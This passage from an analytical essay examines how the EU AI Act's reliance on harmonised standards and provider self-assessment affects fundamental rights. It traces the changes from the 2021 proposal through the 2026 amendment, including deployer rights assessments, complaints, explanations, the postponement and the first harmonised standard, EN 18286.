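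*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) arose when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for access to four standards, mainly on toys, and the Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court held that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. The ruling did not abolish copyright in the standards, and it is unclear whether the Commission must publish all harmonised standards or only release them on request. ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 to defend their rights in the texts.

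These judgments help the rejected applicant read the standard and argue about its meaning, but they give her no say in writing it, and she can sue only after she has been rejected. Political control is limited as well. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a standard but cannot veto it, and the Commission decides on their objections. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, or write common specifications if the standards neglect fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell doubt, however, that it has the staff and technical knowledge to examine every standard thoroughly.

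The strongest reply to Castets-Renard and Besse is that market surveillance authorities can act against a system that meets the standards. The presumption of conformity is rebuttable, and under Article 82 an authority must require corrective action if it finds that a system endangers fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act. But the authority has to find out about the problem first, and until it does, the provider's own assessment is the only one for most systems in Annex III.

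An independent check before launch would fill that gap. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, argues for stronger independent and participatory oversight. Part of this would not need a new law, because Article 43 lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the other uses in Annex III, including recruitment, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

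Independent assessment would remove the provider's conflict of interest, but it would not supply the missing criterion. An outside auditor of the RIOT installation would still have had to decide whether 46% accuracy for people over 70 was acceptable. Participation could help with that decision if people over 70 were among those consulted.

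## From the 2021 proposal to the amended Act of 2026

Castets-Renard and Besse criticised the 2021 proposal. Parliament and the Council changed it considerably before adopting the Act in 2024, and amended the Act in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| | 2021 proposal | Act of 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses most Annex III systems | Provider | Provider | Provider |
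| Presumption of conformity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk | None | Provider decides and registers the system | Same, with a shorter entry in the register |
| Rights impact assessment | None | Some deployers | Same, with less duplication |
| Common specifications | Broad power for the Commission | Fallback only | Unchanged |
| Advisory forum | None | Yes | Unchanged |
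| Right to complain to an authority | None | Anyone | Unchanged |
| Right to an explanation | None | People affected by a decision | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties begin (listed uses) | Two years after entry into force | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties begin (AI in regulated products) | Two years after entry into force | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What stayed the same

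The amended Act keeps the core of the regime they criticised. Providers of most Annex III systems still assess conformity themselves, and systems that follow a cited standard are still presumed to conform.

Providers now have more say in whether their systems count as high-risk than they would have had under the 2021 proposal, which treated every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. Since 2024, a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only turns CVs into a uniform table. The provider must then document this conclusion and register the system, but does not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

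The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), calls this registration indispensable for public accountability but no longer requires the provider to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. A trade union can therefore see which exemption the provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

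The legislator settled some questions about rights itself by banning certain practices. The proposal banned four and the 2024 Act eight. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, now lists nine because the 2026 amendment added systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A provider cannot make a banned practice lawful by following a standard. But Castets-Renard and Besse were writing about high-risk systems, which the Act allows, so the bans do not settle the questions about rights that those systems raise.

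### A rights assessment by the deployer (Article 27)

The proposal did not require any deployer to assess how its use of a high-risk system would affect people's rights. Article 27 now requires some deployers to do so before they first use a system listed in Annex III. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to those groups and who will oversee it. They must also plan what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

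This partly answers the objection, because it moves some of the judgment to the organisation that knows the context. A hospital, unlike the maker of the CV program, knows whether a job involves heavy lifting.

However, Article 27 covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that buys the CV program has to assess it, but the warehouse and the insurance office do not. A deployer that finds a serious risk may still use the system, since Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must stop. Consulting the people affected is only a suggestion in a recital.

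The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to or copy in the relevant parts of their GDPR data protection impact assessment. Companies were already looking for ways to combine the two assessments. Turci (2025), in *Workshop sur la mise en œuvre de l'AI Act*, a summary of a Paris meeting of lawyers and companies, reports that some companies put both assessments in one document and others keep them apart, but most commonly the teams work together on separate documents.

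Reusing text between the two assessments saves work, but they start from different questions. An employer could handle every applicant's data lawfully and securely and still use a criterion, such as heavy lifting, that puts women at a disadvantage. If it copies most of the text from its data protection file, it may never examine that criterion.

### Common specifications and the advisory forum (Articles 41 and 67)

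The 2021 proposal gave the Commission a broad power to write common specifications in place of standards. It could do so if standards were missing or insufficient, or if it saw a need to address a specific safety or fundamental rights concern.

The adopted Article 41 is narrower. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and either the standards bodies refused the request or missed the deadline, or the standard they produced departs from the request or does too little to address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also list no standard that covers the requirement, with none expected within a reasonable period.

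Suppose the Commission cites a standard on bias and then discovers that the standard neglects older applicants. Under the wording of Article 41, the Commission would have to withdraw or restrict the citation before it could write a better rule. Although the adopted Act mentions fundamental rights among the grounds for acting, it addresses Castets-Renard and Besse's concerns on this point less well than the proposal did.

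The new advisory forum brings together companies, civil society and academics to advise the Commission and the member states' AI Board. The Commission has to consult it on requests for standards and on common specifications. CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats, as does the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), so the people who write the standards and the EU's own rights experts at least meet there.

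The forum first met on 19 June 2026, three years after the Commission's original request to CEN and CENELEC, so it could not influence the contents of that request. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November the members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, a digital rights lawyer from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. The members also discussed AI companions and AI agents in small groups. The forum is more balanced than a typical standards committee, but it can only give advice, and the Commission proposes many of the subjects.

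### Complaints and explanations (Articles 85 and 86)

The 2021 proposal gave the rejected job applicant no role. The Act now gives her two rights, and the 2026 amendment leaves the articles that grant them unchanged.

Under Article 85, anyone with reason to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. A complaint under the GDPR is stronger, because the authority must tell complainants the outcome and they can sue it if it does nothing. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission's AI Office use its investigative powers after an Article 85 complaint about a system it supervises.

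Article 86 applies when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She then has the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which the deployer must provide. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems.

This answers the complaint that Article 13 helped the employer and not the applicant. It also deals with the timing problem, since the duty arises after the decision. But the "main elements" may be only a list of the variables that counted most, and an explanation of one decision cannot reveal a pattern such as the ratio of 0.6.

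A national equality body has a better chance of finding the pattern, because Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation they need for their work. This partly answers Besse's question about who besides the bank may see the provider's figures. The 2021 proposal already contained a similar power.

The 2026 amendment sends these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must supply the documents and, if necessary, get them from the provider or deployer without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The change may help a small body that a large company would have ignored, but it also makes that body depend on how quickly another authority acts.

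### Castets-Renard's later work

There is little public record of what Castets-Renard thinks of these changes. Her chapter on whether the risk classification suits consumer protection came out in 2023, before the legislator had finished the Act. Her research chair lists it in a collection on AI governance and consumers edited by M. Ho-Dac and C. Pellegrini. The title shows that she was still asking whom the regime protects, but not whether Articles 27 and 86 satisfied her.

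Castets-Renard has continued to work on standards. Her Canada Research Chair co-hosted Les Conférences' workshop *The Role of Standards in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, organised with the Standards Council of Canada and the L.R. Wilson Chair in E-Commerce Law. The first panel covered power and strategic interests in standardisation, as well as regional differences.

In December 2025 she was due to chair a session on governance by risk in Paris, with speakers from Thales, Airbus and Suzan.ai, according to the programme of Université Paris Dauphine - PSL's *Workshop sur la mise en oeuvre de l’AI Act* (2025). Chairing the session does not imply that she agreed with the speakers, and Turci's summary attributes no opinion to her.

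The session is still useful evidence about companies. Turci records the view that standards give valuable guidance but were not yet available, and that companies should join the negotiations immediately to avoid being excluded. This advice is sensible for Airbus, but it also fits Castets-Renard and Besse's worry, because companies that can afford to take part know that the standards will shape what the law requires of them. The largest compliance projects can cost several hundred thousand euros, so these companies have a good reason to pay for an expert to attend.

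### The postponement

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council say they did this because the standards, common specifications, other guidance and national authorities were late.

The delay is a strong sign of how much the Act depends on standards. Although standards are voluntary, the legislator judged that starting without them would cost too much. The rejected applicant therefore has to wait for her protection, partly because the committee of engineers writing the standards needed more time.

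The Commission originally proposed that the duties should start only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the present dates as the latest possible start. The adopted text drops that condition and fixes the dates. If CEN and CENELEC are late again, the duties will start without their standards unless the legislator postpones them a second time.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. If the company sells its first copy of the CV program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers for years without any conformity assessment. It loses the exemption only if it significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many programs will lose the exemption quickly because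 software changes often, but the exemption gives companies a reason to leave old models unchanged.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who asks for an explanation before then would probably have to rely on the GDPR.

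The other changes to assessment are smaller. All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies may now use a simplified quality management system, an option that the 2024 Act reserved for the very smallest. The Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery regulation. The text describes these as health and safety requirements, so they might leave out protection against discrimination, though machinery is rarely used for decisions such as hiring.

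Two changes should please the Act's critics. For the few systems that both fall under the AI Office's supervision and need outside assessment, the Commission now chooses the notified body, although the provider still pays. Deployers may also process sensitive data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias, which Article 10(5) had allowed only providers to do. An employer could therefore test the CV program on its own applicants by ethnic origin, though the amendment does not require it to.

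### The first harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver their standards. A timeline in the files of the Council of the European Union shows that a new request moved the deadline to August 2026.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package" of measures to save time. A standard that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can now go to publication without the final vote. The national bodies lose a chance to reject the text after seeing how the committee has dealt with the comments. This matters most to groups that cannot attend the meetings and take part mainly by commenting.

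The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It sets out how providers of high-risk systems should run the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard cited so far. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in preparation, but the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

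EN 18286 changes rather little for the CV program, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything". The standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and applies equally to every sector. It gives a presumption of conformity only for the quality management system, so the company would still have to show in its own way that its data and its program's accuracy meet the Act's requirements.

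The claim that standards predominate is therefore still mostly a prediction about content. For biometric systems, slow standardisation even strengthens outside certification for now, because the standards that would let a provider avoid a notified body are unfinished.

### Rights experts and the standards committee

In January 2026, CEN and CENELEC signed an agreement with FRA, the development that most directly addresses Castets-Renard and Besse's concern. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026), the agency will advise JTC 21 on fundamental rights, join discussions and submit contributions. The agreement runs for an initial three years, with annual reviews. FRA intends to contribute both research findings and legal expertise.

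The agreement gives the committee knowledge it lacked, from a public body that does not need a sponsor for its travel. But the agency can only advise, and the committee can disagree with it. The agency also arrived late, since the first mature drafts were meant to be ready for public consultation before the end of 2025. A rights expert can do more while a standard's scope is being set than once only the wording is left to settle. The 35 documents still in preparation will be a better test of the agreement than EN 18286.

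ETUC's newsletter of February 2026 describes the final report of a European working group set up to explain the AI standards and bring more people into the work. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the industry group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) reports that the Commission has also proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one on standardisation. The legislator could use it to add the fundamental rights that the 2012 text leaves out.

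The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, has taken up the secrecy of the standardisation process. A complainant had sent the Commission a legal paper in May 2025 arguing that standardisation must respect the rule of law and the Charter, especially transparency and the right to participate. The Ombudsman's file on the case also covers the range of experts in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman's office announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wanted the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not binding, but they address a concern that Castets-Renard and Besse raised in 2022.
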